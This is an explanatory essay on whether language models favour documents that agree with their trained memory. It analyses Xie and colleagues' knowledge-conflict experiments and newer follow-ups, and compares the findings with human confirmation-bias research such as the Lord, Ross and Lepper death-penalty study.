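# Do language models show confirmation bias? Their preference for documents that agree with what they already know

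## What a model remembers and what it reads

Confirmation bias is the human tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already thinks. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported something similar in large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a prompt included one document supporting the answer a model had learned in training and another contradicting it, the model often gave the learned answer. Whether this is confirmation bias depends on how the model arrived at that answer, so it helps to know how models store facts and how they read documents.

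### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write any chatbot reply, the software around the model picks one token (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps for each new token.

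Facts show up as lopsided probabilities. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the prompt "The capital of Hungary is", after which a model will probably put Budapest. The prompt doesn't contain the city's name, so the name must come from the model. An answer that runs to several tokens has a probability too, which one gets by multiplying:

P(answer | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(second token | prompt, first token) × …

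The upright bar means "given". A researcher can check which of two rival answers the model makes more probable given a particular prompt. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is the log-odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up.

### How a fact gets into the weights

The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that turn the incoming sequence into those probabilities. In training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model picks up facts this way, without anyone entering them individually. For example, text about Hungary often has "Budapest" after "the capital of Hungary is", so the weights shift towards values that make the model predict "Budapest" there.

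Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe this as lossy compression and observed it in a small model trained on artificial biographies. Each biography gave an invented person's name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, in varied sentences. The model first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Its progress then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before it learned which attributes belonged to whom. During the stall, the model formed the circuits that later carry information from a person's name to the point where the answer has to appear.

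To separate knowledge from memorized wording, the researchers tested each person's attributes in sentence patterns that the model had never seen used for that person. Knowing that Paris is France's capital is different from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France." A document can match what a model knows or the wording it has memorized.

Repetition helps a model remember facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to training text and tracked the probabilities the model gave them. The model's knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates and faded unless the fact appeared again. The paper also describes other work in which stating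 a fact in more varied ways markedly improved later recall.

What a model can state from its trained weights, with no document supplied, is usually called parametric memory, because weights are also called parameters. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it in much the same way. A model may also encode facts that it cannot reliably state. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it inside its original passage, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions. (A model may be able to state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to answer who played their first gig there.) GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but frontier models failed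 to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. On the reversed questions, models struggled to produce the answer but had no special trouble picking it out of a list. A document that contains the answer may therefore help partly because the model can recognize an answer it could not produce.

### How a document gets into the prompt

A model can also use information from documents it reads, which leave its weights unchanged. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) coupled a model's parametric memory to a searchable index of Wikipedia, and its title gave the technique its standard name, retrieval-augmented generation. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simple version, in which an ordinary retrieval system finds a relevant passage, the researchers join it to the question, and the model reads both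 as one sequence.

In commercial assistants, the model helps choose its own evidence. According to Google's account of how its Gemini models use search, the model works out whether a search could improve the answer, writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results and composes a reply. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Web search tool*, newer Claude models can also write code that filters the results before they reach the context window, the span of text the model takes in at once. In experiments on conflicting documents, the researcher usually writes or picks the documents and puts them in the prompt.

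Most consumer assistants now search by default, as *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) points out. In its tests of three small commercial models, search raised scores by 25 percentage points on average for looking up entries in the shipping code's list of goods, but had no effect on multiple-choice scores. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected more than 24,000 paired conversations with search-equipped models, found that in settings that call for search, answers are significantly worse when a model relies only on its parametric knowledge.

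In the notation above, supplying documents changes P(answer | question) into P(answer | documents, question). The weights stay the same, but the sequence is longer. The model's memory and the documents both contribute to every token that follows, and no built-in mechanism selects one or the other.

### One question, four arrangements

The Corvane lighthouse is invented, as are the designers and probabilities below. In this example, a model's training text occasionally mentions the lighthouse, and the question is who designed it.

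| What the prompt holds besides the question | Probability of "Rowe" | Probability of "Pell" |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A document crediting Edith Rowe | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| A document crediting Thomas Pell | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Both documents | 0.76 | 0.22 |

A model's memory answer is the answer it gives to a question when it sees no documents, which here is "Rowe". The document crediting Rowe is memory-consistent evidence because it supports the memory answer, and the document crediting Pell is counter-memory evidence because it supports a different one. A prompt that includes both documents contains mixed evidence.

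These labels depend on the model as well as the document. A second model, trained on other text, might answer "Pell" unaided, and the two documents would then swap labels. This is why each model must first be asked the question without documents. Skipping this step can make a lack of knowledge look like a preference for the prompt, as Fouilhé and colleagues show with prompts that assert a false fact and then ask about it. Their smaller models hardly ever gave the true author of a book after a prompt naming a false one, but several of those models could not name a single author in the set without the false statement either, so they had no memory for the prompt to override.

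When the model in the table reads only the document crediting Pell, it changes its answer from "Rowe" to "Pell". So if it answers "Rowe" again when given both documents, the reason isn't that it can't accept a document that contradicts its memory. Adding the Rowe document changed the answer, but it is hard to say how.

### Two conflicts in one prompt

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), sorts conflicts by where the two sides come from. A context-memory conflict is between something in the prompt and the model's parametric memory. An inter-context conflict is between two pieces of supplied text. An intra-memory conflict occurs when the weights yield different answers to different phrasings of one question. A model does not have one clear memory answer if it names Rowe when asked who designed the lighthouse and someone else when asked who its architect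 was.

The Pell document alone produces only a context-memory conflict. Two documents that disagree about a lighthouse built after the model's training ended would produce only an inter-context conflict, because the model has no memory of the lighthouse. Mixed evidence contains both kinds of conflict, because the Pell document contradicts the model's memory and the Rowe document.

That makes the outcome hard to interpret, because models may settle disputes between documents in ways that are unrelated to memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) studied such disputes separately, with 5,781 samples and seven models, and found that the models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. If the Rowe document had come first in the prompt, a model with that tendency could have answered "Rowe" without relying on its memory. An experimenter can shuffle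 the order to average this effect out, but shuffling doesn't remove other differences between the two documents, such as length or style.

### Agreeing with memory is not the same as being right

A memory-consistent document agrees with what the model remembers, which may be true or false. Xie and colleagues give an example of each. Asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, the model correctly answered Paris, and the counter-memory was a fluent paragraph stating that the capital was Néma. The model should follow the memory-consistent document in this case. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, the model answered Martin Ransohoff and supplied a plausible paragraph about his career. The producer was Otto Preminger, as the counter-memory stated, so a model that follows the memory-consistent document repeats its mistake, now with a document that supports it.

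Mistakes of this kind were common. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the version of GPT-4 tested in 2023 answered 50.8% correctly and 48.7% incorrectly without documents. The researchers kept the wrong answers in the experiment because the model's weights store wrong answers as well as right ones.

A correct memory can also become outdated without any change to the model's weights. Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of the men's football World Cup. "Argentina are the world champions" was true from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, but a model trained before that final will still recall Argentina. Xu and colleagues count this as one of two main causes of context-memory conflict. The other is misinformation in the supplied text, in which case the model should rely on its memory. A good system therefore doesn't always follow its documents or always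 follow its memory, and we can't tell from how often a model keeps its memory answer whether it does so for good reasons.

### What "belief" means here

Calling a language model biased can suggest that it has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that we can't conclude a model has beliefs just because it knows the capital of France. A state can represent the world without being a belief, because beliefs are held to a special standard, truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require an internal representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform and actually in use before they call it belief-like. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to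 When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs".

A much thinner sense of belief is enough for the question about documents. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrows a behavioural test from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things that fit with it, when asked directly. From here on, a belief means a stable answer with a probability attached. In the lighthouse case the belief is "Rowe, at 0.70", which implies nothing about inner experience or commitment. Xie and colleagues used a version of this when they asked each question again with the model's own supporting paragraph in the prompt and discarded the cases where the answer changed. They treat the remaining answers as the model's internal beliefs.

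There is some evidence that even the thin notion of belief is useful. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the rest. For highly capable models it did, ranking the held-out responses correctly about 80–95% of the time. It did much less well for weaker models, so I would be cautious about applying the word "belief" to the systems of 2023.

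*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the strength of a single belief from its stability within a wider set of beliefs, and finds that statements with similar support can differ in how fragile they are. A remembered answer is also stable only relative to a way of asking. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the contradicting statement fixed and changed only the form of the question, from a plain question to a sentence opening with "Of course". In one model, Qwen3-14B, this shifted the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

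### Three ways to arrive at "Rowe"

Suppose the model has read both documents and answers "Rowe". It may have shown confirmation bias by giving the Pell document less weight than it would have given an equally good document that agreed with its memory.

The model may instead have used its background knowledge. In the invented table, "Rowe" is about three and a half times as probable as "Pell" both before the model reads anything and after it reads both documents. Two equally strong documents that support opposite answers cancel out, so the original odds remain. A careful person with the same background knowledge would reach the same conclusion.

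Or the model may be responding to something else in the prompt, such as the mere appearance of Rowe's name, a familiar phrase, or the order of the two documents. All of these produce the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show why a model sided with the supporting document.

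## The experiment that gave the finding its name

Xie and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The first version covered the March 2023 releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 (0301 and 0314). The conference version added Google's PaLM 2 and five open models: Qwen-7B, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. All of these models are now several generations old, so their results are of historical interest, but *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, still summarizes the paper as showing a strong confirmation bias towards parametric memory.

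### Making two opposing passages

The questions came from two datasets. PopQA has 14,267 questions built from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples, such as a film, the relation "producer" and the producer's name. StrategyQA has 2,290 true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether an NBA game could fit within the span of the Six-Day War.

The researchers first asked each model questions without giving it any documents, and told it to follow each answer with a paragraph of evidence. This gave them the model's answer from memory and a passage supporting that answer in the model's own words. They dropped the questions a model answered with some form of "I don't know", which made up 11.0% of the PopQA questions for ChatGPT and 0.5% for GPT-4.

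They then chose a rival to each memory answer. If a PopQA memory answer was wrong, they used the true answer from the database, and if it was right, they picked another answer of the same kind. For example, they replaced Vivaldi, who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, with Yasunori Mitsuda, a video game composer. For StrategyQA they swapped true and false. ChatGPT, which was allowed to make up realistic evidence, then wrote a passage supporting each rival answer. For Mitsuda it made up an interview, months of studying Italian opera and a 2019 premiere at La Scala.

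The researchers then ran an entailment check, using a separate model, DeBERTa-V2, to test whether each passage supported its answer. They kept a question only if both passages passed. They compared the model's results with their own judgement on 200 examples and found it 99% accurate.

The last filter was the consistency test, in which each model answered again with its own paragraph in the prompt. On PopQA, ChatGPT changed its answer 4.7% of the time and GPT-4 3.9%. In one case, ChatGPT first said that an NBA game could not fit within the Six-Day War because the war lasted "only six days", then switched to "True" when its prompt included this argument.

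These filters left 7,949 of the 14,267 PopQA questions for ChatGPT and only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. Each model was therefore tested on its own set of questions, so comparisons between models are rough. The filters also favour answers that a model gives consistently, which suits a test of whether it sticks to them.

For the main test, each model chose between the memory answer, the counter-answer and "Uncertain". The researchers used fixed options because free replies often mentioned both names, which made it hard to tell which was the model's answer. The prompt asked for the best choice "according to the given information". It added "and your knowledge" only when all the passages took the same side, so a model that chose its memory answer after reading both sides had not been told to use its knowledge.

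### The memorization ratio

Xie and colleagues measured how often a model kept its answer with a ratio that they took from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*:

memorization ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + counter-answers)

If a model gives its memory answer to 60 questions out of 100, the counter-answer to 30 and "Uncertain" to 10, the ratio is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%, because it excludes the uncertain replies.

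Leaving "Uncertain" answers out of the memorization ratio makes little difference on PopQA, where the models seldom chose that option, but it matters a good deal on StrategyQA. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT gave its memory answer to 33.2% of the StrategyQA questions, the counter-answer to 33.1% and "Uncertain" to 33.7%, so its memorization ratio of 50% covers only two-thirds of the questions. PaLM 2 answered "Uncertain" to 41.8% of the questions and GPT-4 to 20.0%. GPT-4's ratio of 72.8% therefore means that it gave the memory answer to about 58% of all the questions.

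A low ratio can also be misleading. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that for some low-ratio questions, the model may never have known the original answer, so it had no prior answer to keep. Xie and colleagues' filters largely prevent this problem.

### Passages with swapped names

Before 2023, the usual way to contradict a model was to take a true passage and replace the answer with another name. Longpre and colleagues automated this and called it entity substitution. In one passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they replaced Germany with Taiwan. When asked who the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

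The researchers tested versions of T5, a Google text model, with extra training on questions and passages. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. After the swap, the model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The one trained on NewsQA, a set about news stories, did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining replies matched neither name. In a hand-checked sample of 40 of these, nearly half were made up and did not appear in the passage.

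Much of this reliance on memorized answers came from the extra training. For the Natural Questions model, the memorization ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had appeared in that training and 1.5% on those whose answers had not. On questions like those in training, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Given this trend, a reader might have expected the far larger chatbots of 2023 to ignore their documents most of the time.

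There was already evidence against that. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) measured the same ratio for a reader trained with many passages per question and found it was below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. Longpre and colleagues had also found that better passages during training lowered the ratio, apparently because the model learned to rely on them.

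Xie and colleagues repeated the name swap on ChatGPT and, as in the older work, the model tended to keep the answer from its memory. They attribute this to the passages. In their example, a text says that London is the capital of the USA and that the Washington Monument is one of its landmarks. The name has changed, but the surrounding text still points to Washington. A careful human reader would also distrust that passage, so a model's resistance to it is weak evidence of bias.

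When the researchers used passages written from scratch for the rival answer, the models rarely kept their original answers. With two contradicting passages and no supporting ones, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. The researchers also read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its answer despite a single contradicting passage. In 34 of them, the problem lay in the question or passage. Either the passage was ambiguous or contradicted common sense, or the question gave away an answer that the passage contradicted. One passage argued that snow is black. Another claimed that EuroBasket 1953 had included a cycling race, when the question was which sport EuroBasket 1953 plays.

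Recent models also have trouble with half-altered text. *MemoReason* (2026) describes reasoning tests on documents in which researchers replaced a growing share of the names with invented ones. In Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models, accuracy partly recovered once more than half the names were invented, so documents that mixed real and invented names were harder than mostly fictional ones. The tests measured reasoning accuracy and didn't measure which answer a model keeps, but the result fits the view that a swapped name creates a difficulty of its own.

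### One passage on each side

The finding called confirmation bias comes from the mixed prompts, which contain one passage supporting the memory answer and one against it, in random order. The table shows the memorization ratios for these prompts. I calculated the last column from the share of each model's unaided answers that were correct. It gives the ratio that a reader would get by always choosing the true answer.

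| Model and question set | Memorization ratio | Ratio if always choosing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, PopQA | 43.0% | about 50% |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 65.4% | about 51% |
| ChatGPT, StrategyQA | 50.0% | about 69% |
| GPT-4, StrategyQA | 72.8% | about 77% |

Another table in the paper lists GPT-4's PopQA figure as 61.9%. That table may have counted the 5.3% of uncertain replies in the total, which would explain the difference.

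Xie and colleagues compare these figures with the ratios for contradicting passages alone. The ratio was far higher when the prompt also contained the model's own passage, rising from 3.7% to 43.0% for ChatGPT on PopQA. They conclude that the models favour evidence consistent with what they already believe.

I don't think this inference works, because any reader that pays attention to evidence will move towards an answer when someone adds support for it. Consider a reader that has never heard of the Corvane lighthouse and believes whatever it reads. Given two passages crediting Pell, it answers "Pell" every time. Given one passage for Pell and one for Rowe, it has no way to choose and answers "Rowe" about half the time. Its share of "Rowe" answers rises from 0% to about 50%, which is more than ChatGPT's rise, even though it has no memory that could bias it.

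The comparison can also start from the supporting passage alone. The ratio there is about 100% by construction, because the consistency filter kept only questions on which the model repeated its memory answer after reading its own passage. Adding a contradicting passage lowered ChatGPT's ratio on PopQA to 43.0%, a drop of 57 points. The rise that the researchers cite as confirmation bias was 39 points. If a rise on adding the supporting passage shows a bias towards memory, this larger drop should show a bias against it.

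A fairer comparison is with an even split, since a reader with no preference between two equally good passages would have a ratio of 50%. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT was 7 points below 50% on PopQA and exactly at 50% on StrategyQA, so by this standard it did not favor its memory. GPT-4 did, with ratios about 15 points above 50% on PopQA and 23 points above on StrategyQA.

GPT-4's result on PopQA is stronger evidence of confirmation bias than its result on StrategyQA. On StrategyQA, 77.3% of its unaided answers were right, and whenever the memory answer was right, the opposing passage argued for something false. A reader who always picked the truth would have kept the memory answer even more often than GPT-4 did. On PopQA, only about half of its unaided answers were right, so GPT-4 kept its memory answer noticeably more often than such a reader would have. The comparison is rough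 because I took the shares of correct answers from before the filtering, which may have removed right and wrong answers at different rates.

Even the PopQA excess doesn't establish a bias, because a reader with good reasons for its original answer should keep that answer when two equally strong passages contradict each other. The passages also may not have been equally strong, since GPT-4 wrote one and ChatGPT wrote the other.

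### Popular subjects

PopQA records the monthly Wikipedia page views for each question's subject. The more popular the subject, the more often ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their memory answers, and for the most popular questions GPT-4's ratio with mixed evidence reached about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that models form stronger beliefs about popular subjects because those subjects appear more often in the training data, and that this strengthens the confirmation bias. But the ratio also rose with popularity when the prompt contained only the contradicting passage. That prompt had no supporting document to favour, so at least part of the effect must come from how firmly the model already held its answer.

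### Order

The order of the passages sometimes mattered more than whether they agreed with the model's memory. On PopQA, Llama2-7B had a memorization ratio of 33.3% when the memory-consistent passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. The average, about 58%, is 8 points above an even split, but the two orders differ by almost 50 points. Anyone who tested only one order would have reported either extreme confirmation bias or the reverse, depending on which they chose.

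ChatGPT, by contrast, tended to favour whichever passage came first. On PopQA its ratio was about 47% with the memory-consistent passage first and 40% with it last. On StrategyQA the figures were roughly 59% and 42%.

The order of the passages doesn't fully explain the preference for the memory answer. On StrategyQA, Llama2-7B had a ratio of 84.5%, and changing the order moved it by only 2.2 points. That ratio is further above an even split than any of GPT-4's, even though Llama2-7B is a small and much weaker model. So a strong tendency to keep the memory answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model has sophisticated beliefs.

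### More passages, and irrelevant ones

The researchers also varied the number of passages, up to two on each side. To have enough, they added human-written text, using Wikipedia passages for PopQA and, for StrategyQA, the facts its creators had written for each question. The models generally gave the answer that the most passages supported. GPT-4 was harder to persuade than ChatGPT, and it still kept its memory answer noticeably often when two passages contradicted that answer and only one supported it.

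On PopQA, ChatGPT favored its remembered answer when there were two passages on each side, but not in the simplest arrangement, with one on each side. Its memorization ratio was 63.3% with two and 43.0% with one, although the passages were evenly split both times. It's hard to say what caused the rise, because the extra passages changed both the amount of text and who wrote it. A Wikipedia passage also always supports the true answer, so it was on the model's side when the model was right and on the opposing side when it was wrong.

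In another test, the researchers added irrelevant sentences. They used Sentence-BERT, a program that scores how similar two texts are, to find the three sentences most similar to the question that didn't mention the people or things in either answer. When ChatGPT had only irrelevant sentences, it chose "Uncertain" more often as their number grew. When it also had relevant passages, it ignored the irrelevant sentences to some extent, but less well as more were added.

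On StrategyQA, the researchers also split the evidence that ChatGPT had favoured into separate facts, without changing the content. ChatGPT then switched to the other side, whose passage was still in one piece, in 38.2% of cases. If presentation alone can change more than a third of the answers, a modest preference for one side can have causes unrelated to memory.

### A bare answer in place of a passage

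A lesser-known experiment in the paper is better evidence of bias than the comparison in its abstract. The researchers replaced one of the two PopQA passages with a single claim that gave its answer without supporting detail. These are ChatGPT's replies.

| What the prompt held | Memory answer | Counter-answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages in full | 42.7% | 56.7% | 0.6% |
| Bare memory answer, full contradicting passage | 43.9% | 54.9% | 1.2% |
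| Full supporting passage, bare counter-answer | 79.9% | 18.8% | 1.3% |

The counter-answer lost 38 points when the contradicting passage was cut down to its answer alone, but the memory answer gained a point when the supporting passage was cut the same way. The model apparently needed more than a bare statement to accept the counter-answer, but not to accept the memory answer. Xie and colleagues regard this difference as further evidence of strong confirmation bias.

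This argument is harder to dismiss, because the even split can't explain it. If a full passage were worth more than a bare answer, shortening either passage should have made the model less likely to choose that passage's answer. But the paper also gives a possible explanation that doesn't involve confirmation bias, which is that the details of the supporting passage were already in the model's weights. ChatGPT had written that passage from memory a moment earlier, so deleting the details removed nothing the model didn't already have. The contradicting passage was full of invented details that were new to the model, so shortening it removed real content. Separating the two explanations would require a supporting passage with facts the model did not know, and the experiment has none.

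The researchers also measured Llama2-7B's confidence. In 1,000 cases where it gave the counter-answer after reading only contradicting passages, it nearly always assigned that answer a probability of at least 95%. It was just as confident in a sample where it read two passages on each side. The researchers take the second result as a sign of possible confirmation bias, but the model was almost certain whichever answer it gave, so its confidence is weak evidence of whether it weighed the two sides fairly.

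### Tests on newer models

No direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though some recent work comes close. A direct replication would give the model one passage on each side, let it choose, and report the memorization ratio.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models in *Task Matters*. They also began by establishing what each model believed, asking each question in several phrasings and keeping only the stable answers. In one task, the model received a passage that agreed with its belief and one that contradicted it. The instructions did not favour memory or documents, and the right response was to report both answers and the disagreement between them. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradicting passage was plausible and 66.6 when it was far-fetched. The score combines how many of the right answers a model picked with how many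 of its picks were right, so these results mean that GPT-5.2 often failed to report both. But the score doesn't show which answer the model left out, and we would need to know that to call the result confirmation bias.

Their tests with a single passage are easier to interpret. In one, GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Like ChatGPT in 2023, it readily gave up its answer when given a plausible passage, here despite instructions to ignore it. GPT-5.2 still resists implausible passages, though. In a different task, where it was told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones that agreed with it.

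*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested five models on 450 PopQA questions. Each prompt opened with one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by the question. (The director was Gus Trikonis.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models accepted these sentences, without elaborate evidence, as readily as the models of 2023 accepted whole passages. This suggests that models resist a swapped name because of the text around it, and that they will accept a false claim by itself without much supporting text.

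In a second arrangement, the prompt first told the model its earlier answer, then gave the false sentence and asked again. The model could now see both answers, but only the false one came with anything like a source. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 94.2%. When the earlier answer appeared instead as the model's own previous turn in the conversation, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and both followed the false sentence less often for well-known subjects than for obscure ones. DeepSeek V3 had the largest drop, to 53.4%.

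Jeripity Venkata groups this last arrangement with Xie and colleagues' mixed evidence because memory and document are both active in each. I would keep them apart, because a model that has already committed itself in a conversation may be trying to stay consistent with what it wrote, as a person would, while a model given two unfamiliar documents has made no such commitment. The wording of the request had a larger effect than either arrangement. When GPT-5.5 was instructed to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, it followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time.

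## What confirmation bias and biased assimilation mean in people

Xie and colleagues took the term "confirmation bias" from psychology, where it covers several kinds of behaviour. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". He counts only inappropriate support for a belief, so becoming surer of a claim after reading good evidence for it isn't confirmation bias. People with the bias usually don't intend to be one-sided and may not notice that they are, unlike a defence lawyer who presents one side of a case on purpose.

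People can show confirmation bias toward a belief that is true. Nickerson points out that the bias can make people surer of a well-supported belief than the evidence warrants.

### Searching, interpreting and remembering

People can favour their own side when they look for evidence, when they judge it and when they remember it. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) divides political bias into these three forms and treats biased judging as the most typical.

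The best-known experiment on selective search is a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and participants try to find the rule by proposing other triplets. People who suspect "successive even numbers" tend to try triplets such as 8, 10, 12, and the experimenter tells them that these fit. If the rule is "numbers increasing in size", they can keep proposing such triplets without learning that their guess is too narrow. They would learn this by trying 3, 5, 7, which fits the rule but not their guess.

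Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a positive test strategy rather than a wish to be proved right. People using this strategy test cases that should fit if their guess is correct. Such tests can also prove the guess wrong. For example, if someone guesses "numbers increasing in size" and the rule is "successive even numbers", trying 1, 5, 20 gets a "no".

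Selective search played no part in Xie and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers chose the passages.

Biased interpretation is closer to what that experiment tried to measure. Nickerson describes a 1983 study by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. The group that believed she came from a well-off family rated her above her grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor family rated her below it.

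Memory can be selective too. In Deanna Kuhn's research, children and young adults remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it did. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered their own theory. People can also list more reasons for their own side than for the other. Nickerson cautions that they may remember those reasons because they hold the view, or they may hold the view because those are the reasons they can think of.

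Biased assimilation is a form of biased interpretation in which people judge evidence to be stronger or weaker depending on whether it agrees with what they already believe.

### Belief perseverance and motivated reasoning

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their choices. The scores led some participants to think they were far above average and others far below. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, but people given high scores still rated their ability higher than people given low scores did.

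Nisbett and Ross suggested that people look for other support for a belief while they still trust the scores, so the belief no longer rests on the scores alone. Biased assimilation concerns evidence that nobody has withdrawn. Xie and colleagues never told a model that a passage it had relied on was false, so their experiment can't show belief perseverance.

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. It can cause biased assimilation, but people also show confirmation bias about things that don't matter to them. In experiments where people guess the mix of coloured beads in a bag, drawing a bead can make them more confident in their guess even when a bead of that colour would be equally likely if the guess were wrong. Nickerson concludes that any adequate explanation has to cover both motivated and unmotivated cases. A language model therefore doesn't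 need wishes or feelings to show confirmation bias.

### The death penalty study

Most later work starts from a study by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the study, describe its design. Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method supported deterrence across students.

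For each study, the students first read a card with the result and reported any change in their opinions. They then read about the method, along with criticisms and replies. In Guess and Coppock's version, critics object that a different set of ten states might have given the opposite result, and the researchers reply that they tried ten other states and got much the same result. The students rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. They also explained their ratings in writing and again reported any change in their opinions.

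| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it. If one study had been better, both groups should have preferred that one. Opponents weren't impressed by the study on their own side either, so their preference came mainly from a low opinion of the opposing study.

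By the end, supporters reported that they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. Psychologists call this change in opinion attitude polarization. It is a separate finding from biased assimilation, which concerns how people rate the evidence.

When the students had read only a study's result, that the death penalty deters murder, supporters reported a rise of 1.9 points in their belief that it does, and opponents reported a rise of 0.7. After also reading the study's details and criticisms of it, opponents reported a fall of 1.0, apparently because they had found more to object to.

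### Closer scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

Lord and colleagues proposed that people accept evidence at face value when it agrees with their beliefs and examine it critically when it disagrees. Almost any study has flaws, so a reader who looks for flaws in only one of two studies will think that study is worse.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed a step-by-step model of how people judge arguments. In their model, reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader deliberately searches memory for material that undermines it, and counts what they find against the argument when judging its strength. Readers don't start this search when an argument fits their beliefs.

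A simpler explanation is that people have more material in memory supporting their own side, and that this material affects how they judge every argument. If so, people should have about as many thoughts about an argument they agree with as about one they disagree with. Edwards and Smith's model instead predicts that people will take longer to judge arguments they disagree with and will have more thoughts about them, especially refutations.

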